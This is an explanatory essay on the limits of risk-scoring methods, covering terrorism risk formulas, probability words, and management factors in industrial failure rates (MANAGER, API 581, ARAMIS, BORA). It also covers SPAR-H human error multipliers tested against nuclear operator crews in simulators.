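A product can be a poor measure of risk even when its terms are on ratio scales. In a second paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticised a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss. All three could in principle be on ratio scales, which would avoid the renumbering problem, but Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the resulting risks do not add up properly across targets, that they cannot show how best to spend a budget, and that the terms themselves are ambiguous.

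A correlation between threat and vulnerability can reverse a risk ranking. Suppose port A has a threat of 0.5 and an average vulnerability of 0.5, port B has 0.6 for both, and a successful attack would do the same damage at either. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives 0.25 for A and 0.36 for B, so B looks more dangerous. But if A is fully guarded half the time and unguarded the other half, and attackers strike only when it is unguarded, every attack succeeds and the true figure for A is 0.5, which is higher than B's.

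A supporter of the formula can reply that vulnerability should mean the chance of success given that an attack occurs, which at port A is 1. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answer that this chance depends on how the attacker decides when to strike, and the formula has no term for that. In their example, everyone agrees that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B 60 per cent. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can save 900,000 of them by guarding against one plan, or 800,000 by guarding partly against both. Under the standard analysis, the defender guards only against B because it looks more attractive.

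But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. Guarding only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Guarding against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The original probabilities were correct, but the attacker acted on better information than the defender had.

Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, objected that such toy examples did not prove that the critics' methods would work on real terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, though their examples cannot show how often the formula misleads in practice. But they also point out that nobody has shown that it does better than chance, and the burden of proof should fall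 on those who want to use it to decide how to spend money.

### Words as scores

Words such as "unlikely" and "very low" are also ordinal, and people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave an example in a 1964 essay. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

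A table that gives each probability word a fixed range settles what the writer means, as long as the writer follows it, but readers may still understand the word differently. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested such a table in 2009 by asking readers to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As Eight to Late notes in *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), readers' interpretations can vary hugely even when they have specific guidelines. Printing the range beside the word each time would let readers rely less on memory.

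Even a reader who follows the table gets a range, not a single number. The frequency table that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service defines "low" as 0.0001 to 0.00099, and most of its other levels also span a factor of ten. If a risk is the product of three factors and each is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The table's words can also conflict with its figures. It describes a very high frequency as something that "will undoubtedly happen", but also as any frequency above 0.1.

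Many AI companies do not yet have even a table. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without numbers, a change from "very low" to "low", like the one in Anthropic's August 2026 report, could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

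### Turning a score into a multiplier

A score can become a legitimate multiplier if someone observes how often failures occur at each level. Suppose inspectors grade operators' training at many chlorine stores, with equal numbers of stores in each grade, and then watch 100 emergency drills per grade. The base rate across all the drills is 0.2, the same as in the original event tree.

| Training grade | Failures in 100 drills | Multiplier on the base rate |
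|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 4 (worst) | 40 | 2 |

The multiplier comes from the failures, and the analyst uses the grade only to find the right row. Renaming grade 4 as grade 10 would not change the multiplier. The digits also don't show how uneven the steps between grades are, since operators in grade 4 fail four times as often as those in grade 2.

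The drills test only whether the operator closes the valve, so the multiplier belongs on that branch of the event tree. Drills with correct warnings could anchor a socio-technical alignment score for the hydrogen station in the same way. The inspectors would have to grade each site before seeing the results, or the failures would influence the grades.

Multipliers estimated from small samples are very uncertain. With 40 failures in 100 drills, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier in the bottom row is about 1.5 to 2.5, assuming the base rate is known. With 4 failures in 10 drills, it would be about 0.6 to 3.7, so the worst-trained operators might be better than average. The double failure that releases the chlorine is too rare for anyone to collect 100 examples. Analysts who want to anchor a score therefore have to count more frequent events, such as failed drills or small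 leaks, and assume that the rate of rare accidents changes in proportion.

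## Management factors in industrial failure rates

Most of the multipliers that industry uses to adjust failure rates for safety management are based largely on judgment rather than on counts of failures at each audit grade. In the early 1980s, chemical companies began asking for risk assessments that accounted for how well they managed safety, as Anderson recalls in *European State-of-the-Art Research* (1998), and regulators later wanted the same for their own purposes. Researchers responded with audits and decided how much a score should change the failure rate.

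### From audit to multiplier

Failure rates could affect where people were allowed to build houses, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, used generic rates to calculate risk when advising local councils on building near hazardous plants. Hurst, Bellamy and Wright (1992), in *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards*, explain that these rates reflect management only "in a non-specific way", so a careful company and a careless one with the same tanks would get the same restrictions around their sites. According to Williams and Hurst, the rates also came mainly from power stations and large chemical works, whereas the two chlorine sites they compared had five or six people on duty by day and one at night.

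Williams and Hurst used an audit called MANAGER, which covers twelve areas, including written procedures, maintenance, training, control room alarms and emergency resources. An assessor asks, for example, whether the operating procedures cover start-up and shutdown, and whether their style suits the people who follow them. The assessor then makes an overall judgment, which a scoring scheme converts into a management factor. An average plant gets 1, a completely good one 0.1 and a completely bad one 100. Analysts multiply the frequency of the failures that start accidents by this factor.

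The thousandfold range comes from a 1982 study of the Rijnmond industrial area in the Netherlands, in which the failure frequencies of many components seemed to vary by about that much. Williams and Hurst add that better management might have prevented or safely contained more than 80 per cent of the pipe and vessel failures in another review. Neither figure is a good basis for the scale. Pipes also fail at different rates because of what flows through them, so management does not explain all of the variation. If perfect management would prevent 80 per cent of an average plant's failures, the best possible factor would be 0.2, and a factor of 0.1 would require it to prevent 90 per cent.

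The scale extends further for bad plants than for good ones because Williams and Hurst think that, in an industry that is already fairly safe, safety is easier to lose than to improve. Assessors had carried out about fifty such audits by 1992, and the factors ranged from 0.5 to 8, far from both ends of the scale.

The two chlorine companies scored 0.9 and 1.7. One had a safety policy that settled conflicts between safety and production, while the other's policy was much less clear. Staff in one company trusted their senior managers, but staff in the other were unimpressed by theirs. The company without comprehensive job descriptions seemed, if anything, to do better for staff, so the audit did not simply reward paperwork. The scores had a large effect on the area of land within a given level of risk, though whether they predict accidents is a separate matter. Individual risk fell to 1 in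 100,000 a year at 290 metres from the better-managed site and at 400 metres from the other. If the zones are circles, the second covers 90 per cent more land.

HSE's own researchers tried to rely less on the assessor's overall impression. They classified past accidents by their direct cause, the underlying cause and the safeguard that should have caught the problem. Overpressure was the direct cause of 45 per cent of the 230 vessel failures they studied, but an auditor cannot inspect a company's "overpressure management". The underlying causes were more useful. For example, 29 per cent of the failures began with a design fault that a proper hazard study would have caught. Hurst and colleagues proposed using these percentages as the weights of the audit areas, so human factors in normal operation would make up 24 per cent of the score for vessels. An auditor could then ask more questions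 about one area without increasing its influence on the score.

The auditors also looked for complete control loops. For training, this meant a standard, a system for teaching people to that standard, a check that the teaching had worked, and a way of revising it if it had not. HSE first turned this research into an audit called STATAS, which Hurst and Ratcliffe describe in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*. A European project from 1992 to 1994 then used a related audit, PRIMA, and a questionnaire on attitudes to safety at six hazardous sites in four countries.

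A management factor can matter most when a regulator sets a numerical limit. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform, British authorities proposed that the refuge on an offshore installation should fail to protect its occupants no more than once in a thousand years, or 0.001 times a year. For example, a platform with a calculated refuge failure frequency of 0.0007 a year would pass if its management were average, but a management factor of 1.7 would raise the frequency to 0.0012, above the limit. Hurst and colleagues asked whether the assessment of refuges should include management, and called their work exploratory.

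### The management factor in API 581

The American Petroleum Institute put a management factor into a method that refineries now use around the world. Its recommended practice 581 helps companies decide when to inspect pressure vessels, pipes and tanks. By "failure" it means that a component leaks or bursts. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology*, a handbook for software that applies the method, gives the main formula:

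P(t) = GFF × F × D(t)

P(t) is the probability of failure at time t. GFF is the generic failure frequency, a base rate for the type of equipment, taken from industry records. D(t) is the damage factor, which depends on how the component corrodes or cracks, how long it has been in service and how well inspectors have checked it. F is the management systems factor, which applies equally to every component in the facility.

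A company scores its management out of 1,000, usually with a questionnaire, and converts the score to a percentage, s. The factor is then:

F = 10^(1 − 0.02 × s)

A management score of zero gives a factor of 10, and a perfect score gives a factor of 0.1. The table applies the formula to the same vessel at three imaginary plants. The vessel has a generic failure frequency of 0.00003 a year and a damage factor of 50, and each company wants to inspect it before its probability of failure exceeds 0.003 a year.

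| Score | s | F | Probability of failure per year | Damage factor at which the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 35% | 2.0 | 0.0030 | 50 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0015 | 100 |
| 800 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 400 |

The first plant has to inspect the vessel now. The third can wait until the damage factor is eight times as high, although the metal is in the same condition at both. Within each plant, the management factor cannot change which vessel is most urgent, because it multiplies every vessel's failure rate by the same number. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview* notes that companies can set the factor in the software for a whole site or separately for each plant or unit, which reduces this limitation a little.

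Because the score is in the exponent, each extra point reduces the probability of failure by the same proportion. An extra 150 points halves it, whether the score rises from 200 to 350 or from 800 to 950, and whether the company earns the points by training inspectors or by tidying its records. The formula also assumes that an average plant scores 500 out of 1,000. If the plants that supplied the failure records would typically have scored 650, the formula would give them a factor of 0.5 and predict half as many failures as they had.

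API now describes the method more modestly. *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) offered "quantitative procedures", while *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2025) calls its procedures "semiquantitative". The output is still a probability per year, but the answers to a questionnaire can change it by a factor of a hundred.

### The call to retire API 581

Kaley (2025) proposed in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* that the industry stop developing the method. Kaley has served on API committees and credits risk-based inspection with reducing leaks and saving lives. But the industry project behind API 581 began in 1993, when its members thought computers were too weak for a fully quantitative model, and Kaley argues that computers no longer have this limitation.

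BIC Magazine's *It's time to evolve RBI beyond 30-year-old technology* summarises complaints about risk-based inspection (RBI). The method uses single values where it should use ranges, which can make a probability of failure too high or too low. It makes little use of decades of pipe thickness measurements. It models piping too crudely and leaves inspectors to choose where on a pipe to look. If a unit runs outside its operating limits, someone may order an inspection, but the calculated risk does not change. Owners get most of the benefit in the first five to ten years, and Kaley expects small revisions to add little more.

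The summary is sponsored content from Pinnacle, Kaley's employer, which sells a fully quantitative alternative. The complaints could still be right, but readers have reason to ask for evidence that Pinnacle's product prevents more leaks. The complaints do not include the management factor, even though it can change the results more than many of the refinements Kaley wants.

Alvarado (2025), the editor of the journal that published Kaley's article, responded two months later in *Editor's Note* without taking a side on retirement. Alvarado wrote that companies could adopt statistics and AI gradually or all at once, but that their methods had to be technically defensible and comply with API 580. This companion document sets minimum requirements without prescribing a formula, and one requirement is that the basis of any software must be documented. A company that uses the management factor would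 have trouble meeting the spirit of that requirement, because it would have to explain why 150 points halve the chance of a leak.

Better measurements would solve part of the problem. If a badly run plant neglects corrosion, its pipes get thinner, and a model with enough thickness readings will account for the damage without any data on management. An analyst who also applied a management factor to those pipes would count some of the neglect twice. But thickness readings don't measure whether the night shift would notice a leak and close the right valve.

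### Linking the audit to single causes

European researchers had already started a project in 1995, called I-Risk, to replace the plant-wide factor. They wanted the audit to change individual inputs of a risk model, such as how often technicians test a valve or how long a repair takes. Ioannis Papazoglou and Olga Aneziris, of the Greek research centre Demokritos, built the technical model for the first trial, which covered loading chlorine into road tankers. Such models trace a release back to basic events, the individual equipment failures and human errors that can combine to cause it.

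Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in twenty years on average and technicians test it every year. A fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of order about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.5). If managers let the tests slip to every two years, this rises to about 5 per cent. An auditor can find the actual interval in the maintenance records, so nobody has to guess how much to multiply the risk for "poor maintenance".

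Other inputs need more judgment. I-Risk's auditors assess eight systems that supply what each job needs, including competent staff, motivation, clear procedures and the right spare parts. Component repair time alone has seventeen parts, from the wait before work starts to the equipment's return to service, and management can influence each of them. Combining all the influences gave more than 8,000 possible points to assess.

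An audit of every point would take longer than any company would accept. For a trial at a Dutch oil refinery, the researchers reduced the number of points to below 500 by grouping those that depended on the same company systems, and during the audit they found that about 120 might be enough. After three days of preparation on site, they interviewed nineteen people in three days. Their technical model contained 59 events, ten of them human errors. Anderson called the trial a considerable success, but the team had not yet estimated how much the audit's findings changed the refinery's risk. The trial therefore showed that such an audit was possible, but not whether the extra detail improved the risk estimate.

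### Rating barriers with ARAMIS

ARAMIS, a European method from 2004, needs far fewer judgments because it links management to types of barrier. Duijm (2017) explains the calculation in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*. The analyst starts with each barrier's design probability of failure, the lowest it can achieve with proper maintenance and operation. Auditors then rate eight management issues from 0 to 100 per cent, and a table gives each issue a weight for each type of barrier. For example, inspection and maintenance has a weight of 17 per cent for a relief valve and none for an operator's response to an alarm, while competence has a weight of 72 per cent for the operator's response and none for the valve.

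The formula is easiest to read as an exponent:

q(operational) = q(design)^(1 − Σ Bᵢ(1 − Sᵢ))

Sᵢ is the rating of issue i and Bᵢ is its weight. Duijm's example is a chemical reactor that can overheat. Its relief valve has a design failure probability of 0.001. The audit rates purchasing and installation at 100 per cent and maintenance at 80 per cent, so the sum is 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034. The operational probability is therefore 0.001^0.966 = 0.00127, about a quarter higher than the design value. The failure probability of the recipe check, which depends on people, rises from 0.1 to nearly 0.2. The calculated frequency of the worst accident, a burst vessel, doubles, even though every issue is rated at least 75 per cent.

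ARAMIS starts from a perfectly supported barrier, so its audit can only lower the barrier's estimated reliability. The method therefore has no neutral score for average management and does not need to define an average plant. However, the design value must exclude failures caused by poor management, so a failure rate taken from the records of ordinary plants would be unsuitable.

The exponent also causes problems at low ratings. For barriers that depend on rules or skills, the weights add up to 2.33, so if every issue had a rating of 57 per cent, the exponent would be zero and the barrier would be certain to fail. At 50 per cent, the recipe check would have a failure probability of about 1.5, which is impossible. An analyst can cap the result at 1, but a barrier in a mediocre company would then already count as certain to fail, and further neglect would not raise its calculated failure probability.

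Duijm found the general issues too abstract for people who work at a plant. They know the maintenance plan for a particular valve and the training for a particular alarm, and can easily attach these measures to the barrier in the diagram. Regulators, who can only make spot checks, have more use for general ratings. Duijm also says the relation between management and barrier quality needs to be better understood.

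### A worked BORA adjustment

In the Norwegian BORA method, experts choose the weights separately for each event. BORA succeeded the 2001 method covering staff competence and gas leaks, which the offshore industry never adopted. According to Vatn, one weakness of the earlier method was that it did not extend the risk model to the causes of failure. Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues began with those causes in *Operational Risk Analysis* (2007). They read investigation reports on leaks from Norwegian platforms, identified the errors and faults that started them, and drew the barriers that should have prevented each error or fault from becoming a leak.

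Each event has an average probability from industry data, and the analyst adjusts it for conditions on the platform:

P(revised) = P(average) × Σ wᵢQᵢ

The conditions are called risk-influencing factors. Their weights, wᵢ, add up to 1 and reflect how much each condition matters for that event. Experts also grade each condition from A (the best standard in the industry) through C (the average) to F (the worst practice), and Qᵢ converts the grade into a number. The experts estimate the lowest and highest probabilities the event could have, which set Q for A and F. C always gives 1, and the other grades are evenly spaced in between.

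One example is the event that a second person should check a job but does not. Its average probability is 0.01, and the probability can range from one third to three times that average. The weights in the table come from a BORA workshop, but the grades are invented.

| Condition | Weight | Grade | Q | Weight × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work practice | 0.45 | E | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| Supervision | 0.27 | D | 1.67 | 0.45 |
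| Communication | 0.18 | B | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Time pressure | 0.09 | D | 1.67 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.99 | | | 1.77 |

The revised probability is 0.01 × 1.77, or about 0.018. The weights add up to slightly less than 1 because of rounding. If the manager brought work practice up to the industry average, the probability would drop to 0.012. The same improvement in supervision, from D to C, would only reduce it to 0.016.

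The result depends heavily on the range the experts consider possible, so experts who agree about every condition on the platform could still disagree threefold about the probability. If they had thought that the event could be only half or twice as likely as average, the same grades would give 0.014. With a range from one tenth to ten times the average, the grades would give 0.047. The result also depends on the steps between grades, for which Vatn recommends equal ratios rather than equal differences when the range covers more than a factor of ten. Using equal ratios on each side of the average would reduce 0.047 to 0.029.

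Haugen and colleagues also work through a scenario in which a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. There are 28 operations a year, the error happens in 0.3 per cent of them, and the technician fails to catch it about a third of the time when checking the work. That makes 28 × 0.003 × 0.337 = 0.0283 leaks a year on an average platform. They then assume slightly worse than average conditions, with a D for time pressure, work practice and the labelling of equipment, and a C for everything else. The leak frequency almost triples, to 0.0842 a year, because the technician makes more mistakes and misses more of them.

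If a second person checks the work, the leak frequency falls by 80 per cent on the average platform, to 0.0056. On the worse platform it falls by only 68 per cent, to 0.0270, because the same haste and bad habits affect the checker. An analyst who multiplied 0.0056 by a single plant-wide factor of 3 would get 0.017 for the worse platform, well below BORA's figure of 0.0270, and would overestimate the benefit of the check there.

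BORA's weighted sum treats time pressure and incompetence as separate contributions, although an untrained person in a hurry may pose more risk than the sum indicates. Vatn also notes that BORA puts all the conditions on one level, even though poor management can cause both time pressure and bad supervision. A successor, Risk_OMT, uses a network of probabilities to represent these links and the uncertainty about the grades.

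### One factor or many

The methods differ in which number they change, what they treat as neutral and how far a judgment can move the result.

| Method | What the judgment changes | Neutral point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANAGER | Frequency of failures that start accidents | Average plant | 0.1 to 100 times |
| API 581 | Failure probability of every component | Score of 500 out of 1,000 | 0.1 to 10 times |
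| ARAMIS | Failure probability of each barrier | Perfect management | Upwards only |
| BORA | Probability of each error, fault and barrier failure | Grade C, the industry average | Chosen by experts for each event |

A plant-wide factor needs only a base rate and an audit, which suits a regulator who has to compare many sites and may not have a detailed model of each. The experts' judgment enters mainly through the design of the questionnaire and the conversion from score to factor, so critics know what to examine. HSE's weights are the easiest to defend because they come from counts of past failures, but those counts determine only the relative importance of each audit area. They do not establish that the worst site should be rated a hundred times as dangerous as the average one.

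The factor can also leave out part of the effect, because MANAGER changes only how often accidents begin. If Company B's factor of 1.7 were applied to the leaks in the original chlorine example, the worst accident would become 1.7 times as frequent. But if the company's poor management also made the automatic valve and the operator 1.7 times as likely to fail, the accident would be almost five times as frequent (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9).

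A barrier-level method can represent this, but it needs a model of the accident, a probability for every event, and weights and grades for the conditions behind each event. BORA's researchers had hoped to publish default weights for companies that could not hold workshops, but gave up because they could not get access to enough platforms. Experts therefore choose the weights, the ranges and often the grades, and may have to do this for a dozen events in one model. The report defends this by arguing that the numbers are less important than the message of a systematic analysis.

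A low MANAGER score in training suggests that the company should train people better, but not which people or for which task. BORA can give managers more specific guidance by estimating how many leaks better supervision would prevent and how many a second check of the valves would prevent. The comparison may be useful even if both estimates are too high, provided they are too high by about the same proportion.

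More detailed scoring does not help if the grades are too lenient. In one BORA case study, two or three members of the platform's operations staff took part in the scoring. They agreed easily and never gave a grade below D, and every adjustment factor came out at 1 or less. The platform had leaked more often than average, so the adjustment moved the estimate away from the platform's own record. Haugen and colleagues could not tell whether conditions there were good or the experts were too optimistic.

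## Human-error probabilities and performance shaping factors

Optimistic ratings are easier to detect in the nuclear industry, because researchers can put a crew of operators in a simulator, give them an accident and count how often they fail. Nuclear analysts estimate the chance of such failures with human reliability analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses one of the simpler methods, SPAR-H, in its own risk models of American reactors. The analyst starts with a base rate for human error and multiplies it by a number for each performance shaping factor, a condition such as stress, training or time pressure that makes an error more or less likely.

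### From a base rate to an error probability

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the calculation into five steps. The analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, such as by pressing a button, and has a nominal error probability of 0.001. Nearly every task in a reactor model involves both, so an analyst who leaves one out has to justify it.

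The second step is to rate eight factors. Each has a nominal level with a multiplier of 1. The table gives the other multipliers, as listed in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007).

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Differences for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10, extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 | None |
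| Stress | Extreme 5, high 2 | None |
| Complexity | High 5, moderate 2, obvious diagnosis 0.1 | No multiplier below 1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10, high 0.5 | Low 3 |
| Procedures | Not available 50, incomplete 20, poor 5, symptom-oriented 0.5 | No multiplier below 1 |
| Ergonomics (instruments and controls) | Missing or misleading 50, poor 10, good 0.5 | None |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5 | None |
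| Work processes | Poor 2, good 0.8 | Poor 5, good 0.5 |

If the crew has too little time for the task, or the operator is incapacitated, the analyst sets the probability of error to 1 without multiplying anything.

Analysts should rate a factor only if they know enough about it and it has a real influence on the task. Otherwise they leave it at nominal. A task without a written procedure therefore gets a 1 rather than a 50 if the analyst thinks the crew can manage without one. Similarly, an analyst who knows nothing about a crew's training enters the same number as one who has checked it and found it ordinary.

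The third step is the multiplication. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes in the steam generators and boils the water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. Suppose an analyst rates stress as high and the diagnosis as moderately complex, and leaves everything else at nominal:

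Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

Either error: 0.04 + 0.002 − 0.04 × 0.002 ≈ 0.042

The subtraction removes the cases in which the crew makes both errors, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

In the fourth step, the analyst considers dependence, because a crew that has misunderstood the accident may make its next error for the same reason. The fifth step sets a minimum error probability of 0.00001. Without it, rating every factor at its best level would give a combined multiplier of 0.0001 and a diagnosis error probability of one in a million. Whaley and colleagues point out that a man in his forties has about the same chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an analyst working at that level would also have to account for operators collapsing at the controls.

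### Keeping the probability below one

Now suppose that the radiation indicators have failed, and the analyst rates the instruments as missing or misleading. The product of the factors for diagnosis becomes 2 × 2 × 50 = 200, and 0.01 × 200 gives an impossible probability of 2. Whaley and colleagues give a correction for such cases:

HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the nominal rate and F is the product of the factors. In the example, HEP = 2/2.99, or about 0.67.

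This formula multiplies the odds of an error by F, like the odds multiplier in the chlorine example. To see why, start with the probability that the crew makes no error:

1 − HEP = (N × (F − 1) + 1 − N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = (1 − N) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

HEP and 1 − HEP have the same denominator, which disappears when one is divided by the other:

HEP / (1 − HEP) = F × N / (1 − N)

The left side is the odds of an error under the actual conditions, and N/(1 − N) is the odds under nominal conditions. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 200 gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67.

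Whaley and colleagues introduce the correction for results above 1, but applying it only then can make a simpler accident appear more likely to end in failure than a harder one. If the diagnosis with failed indicators were not complex, F would be 100 and the plain product would be exactly 1, so the correction would not apply. The crew's estimated chance of success would then be zero in the simpler accident but one in three in the harder one. Applying the correction every time avoids this, giving failure probabilities of 0.50 for the simpler accident and 0.67 for the harder one. It also changes the earlier 0.04 to 0.039.

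Even with the correction, it may be wrong to multiply the factors. Multiplying them assumes that each condition changes the odds by the same proportion, whatever the other conditions are. Bayes' theorem would justify this if stress and poor training were independent both among crews that fail and among crews that succeed.

SPAR-H triples the error rate for a badly trained operator's actions at any level of stress. In THERP, the 1983 handbook that supplied many of SPAR-H's numbers, the effect of stress depends on the operator's skill. According to Boring and Blackman, severe stress can multiply a skilled operator's errors by five and a novice's by ten, while very low stress multiplies both by the same amount. They acknowledge that conditions may not act separately or have effects that multiply, as SPAR-H assumes they do. Conditions can also share a cause, such as a shortage of time that creates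 stress, and Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count such a cause twice.

### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman wrote their history because the official manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. The nominal 0.01 is THERP's median estimate for failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The nominal 0.001 comes partly from the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for operating a switch by mistake. The time multipliers also follow THERP, which puts the probability of a failed diagnosis at 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. The developers based complexity on the number of simultaneous alarms, with three for a nominal task, four for a moderately complex one and six for a highly complex one.

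Some SPAR-H multipliers match their THERP sources only loosely. The multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments comes from a THERP figure of 0.05 for operating a control that works against most people's expectations, which is a different problem from working with a failed radiation indicator. The THERP figure is also for an action, but SPAR-H applies the same multiplier to diagnosis, where the base rate is ten times as high.

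The multiplier for missing procedures has changed even more. THERP has a table in which people make twice as many errors when they check work without written materials. The 1995 version of SPAR-H used a multiplier of 10 for missing procedures, and the 2005 version uses 50, based on a different THERP table.

Where THERP had no figures, SPAR-H's developers used their own judgment. They inferred the benefits of good training and good equipment without any direct link to data, and kept these multipliers modest to avoid giving too much credit. They had little evidence about unfit operators, so they started with a cautious multiplier of 25. They gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10, the same as poor training or missing procedures, because they considered it similar. They later revised both multipliers using two European methods, HEART and CREAM. Data on extreme stress are scarce because it is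 hard to study ethically. THERP puts the probability of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, and SPAR-H puts it at 0.05.

Published accounts disagree about the multiplier for symptom-oriented procedures, which tell a crew how to keep the reactor safe without first identifying the accident. Whaley and colleagues write that giving credit for these procedures lowers the error probability tenfold, but Boring and Blackman's multiplier of 0.5 only halves it.

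### Fourteen crews in a simulator

A multiplier that can be traced to an older table may still not predict errors. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA) against the performance of fourteen crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews faced an ordinary and a complicated version of two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater (the steam generators' water supply). The organisers defined fifteen ways a crew could fail, such as not isolating the leaking generator.

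Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions, two of them using SPAR-H. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

All fourteen crews isolated the leaking generator in the ordinary tube rupture, but seven failed to do so when the radiation indicators did not work. Even without the highest and lowest predictions, the predictions for any one failure differed by up to a factor of 100 for the tube ruptures and slightly more than 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator could not choose one as a safe upper estimate.

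Many analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed.

The study provides much less evidence about easy tasks. If none of fourteen crews fails, the 90 per cent interval for the probability of failure still runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions that differ a thousandfold can all be consistent with the result. Fourteen crews were enough to test whether analysts recognise a hard task, but too few to check SPAR-H's value of 0.001 for a simple action, which implies an average of one error in a thousand attempts. The assessors therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts had ranked the tasks correctly and identified the actual difficulties.

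### Two SPAR-H teams

The two SPAR-H teams used the same manual but made different choices. One team came from Idaho National Laboratory and included Whaley and Blackman, who had helped write the literature on the method. The other team, from the regulator, treated most tasks as action only because the crews were following written procedures, and cited the manual in support. The Idaho team included diagnosis in every task in the feedwater accidents. The choice of whether to include diagnosis changes the base rate tenfold by itself.

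The teams also classified misleading indicators differently. The regulator's team counted them as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, while the Idaho team counted them as ergonomics, where the multiplier can be 50. The table applies each choice to the tube rupture with failed indicators, using plain multiplication and leaving every other factor at nominal. It does not reproduce either team's actual estimate.

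| Task type | Indicators rated as high complexity | Indicators rated as misleading instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosis and action | 0.055 | 0.53 |

Two classification decisions change the result by a factor of about 100, even though the analysts agree on everything that happened in the control room. The highest figure is close to the seven failures in fourteen, but this only weakly supports the multiplier of 50, because an analyst who also rated stress as high would have predicted almost certain failure.

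The NRC's assessor thought the regulator's team had followed the manual correctly, even though the team's predictions for the hardest tasks were too low. Under the 2011 guidance, analysts should now normally include diagnosis and count failed instruments under ergonomics. They still have to decide whether a task is moderately complex, with a multiplier of 2, or highly complex, with a multiplier of 5.

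The treatment of dependence caused further errors. In the complicated feedwater accident, seven of ten crews did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators dried out. Most analysts expected that a crew that missed this deadline would probably also miss the next one, before core damage. All seven crews met it. By then they had new information about the state of the plant, which a rule based on "same crew, same place" does not take into account.

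For the ordinary version of the accident, the Idaho team's adjustment for dependence raised the predicted probability of missing the second deadline from 0.058 to 0.19, although the analysts considered this failure unlikely. The simulator could not test that prediction, because no crew missed the first deadline.

### Several teams for every method

In the first experiment, SPAR-H was the only method that more than one team had applied in the same form, so it was hard to separate the faults of the methods from those of the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second experiment meant to confirm and extend the first. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams for each. The teams also visited the American plant that provided the crews, watched a crew train and interviewed the trainers, which the analysts in the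 first experiment had not been able to do.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports results for four crews and three scenarios. In the hardest task, the reactor's main coolant pumps lost the water that cools and protects their seals, while a failed electrical panel set off many other alarms. The crews had seven to nine minutes to stop the pumps and start a backup supply, and all four failed. All three crews that attempted the easiest task, an ordinary tube rupture, succeeded.

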